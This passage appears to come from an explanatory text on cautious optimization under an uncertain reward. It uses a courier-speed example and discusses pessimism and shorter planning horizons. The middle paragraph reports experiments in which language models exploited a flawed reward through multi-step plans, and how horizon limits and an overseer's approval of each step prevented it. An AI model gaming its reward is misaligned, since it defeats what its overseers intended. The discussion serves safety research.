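Whether caution is worth its price depends on how much there is to gain and how likely the gain is. Riding at 20 km/h is worth 17.0 to the couriers whatever they think of higher speeds. Riding at 60 km/h might be worth 46.8, as the straight line predicts, or −20. If these are the only two possibilities and $p$ is the probability that the line is right, 60 km/h has the higher expected value when

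$$46.8\,p-20\,(1-p)>17.0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>0.55.$$

The bicycle records are the same in both cases, so $p$ has to be estimated from other evidence. If the −20 were replaced by −10,000 for a fatal accident, the required probability would be 0.997, and losing a few points of reward would matter little by comparison.

In other settings the lost reward matters more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making agents optimize less strongly for their target is an inefficient safeguard, because it would restrict their planning everywhere, including where the goal is correct. This objection is strong against a uniform limit on optimization, but weaker against pessimism with a good uncertainty estimate, which restricts the optimizer only where the reward is in doubt.

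The same work discusses shortening the agent's planning horizon, so that training never rewards it for consequences beyond a time limit. It cites an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which a shorter horizon, combined with an overseer's approval of each step, prevented language models from exploiting a flawed reward through multi-step plans. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found slightly smaller falls in true return when agents gave less weight to future rewards. The combined approach depends on the overseer recognizing a good step before seeing where it leads.

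Caution can also be temporary. Suppose the company assumes that the slope changes by at most 0.14 per km/h, and has couriers try each new speed and report its value before the company changes the speed again. If their reports are accurate, the speed with the highest guaranteed value is 22 km/h at first, then 25, 26 and 27 as the reports come in. After four trials the couriers have a speed worth 19.7 out of a possible 20, and each step was certain to be an improvement if the assumption holds. If it doesn't, perhaps because the city has banned speeds above 25 km/h, the company would find out from the trial at 26 km/h.
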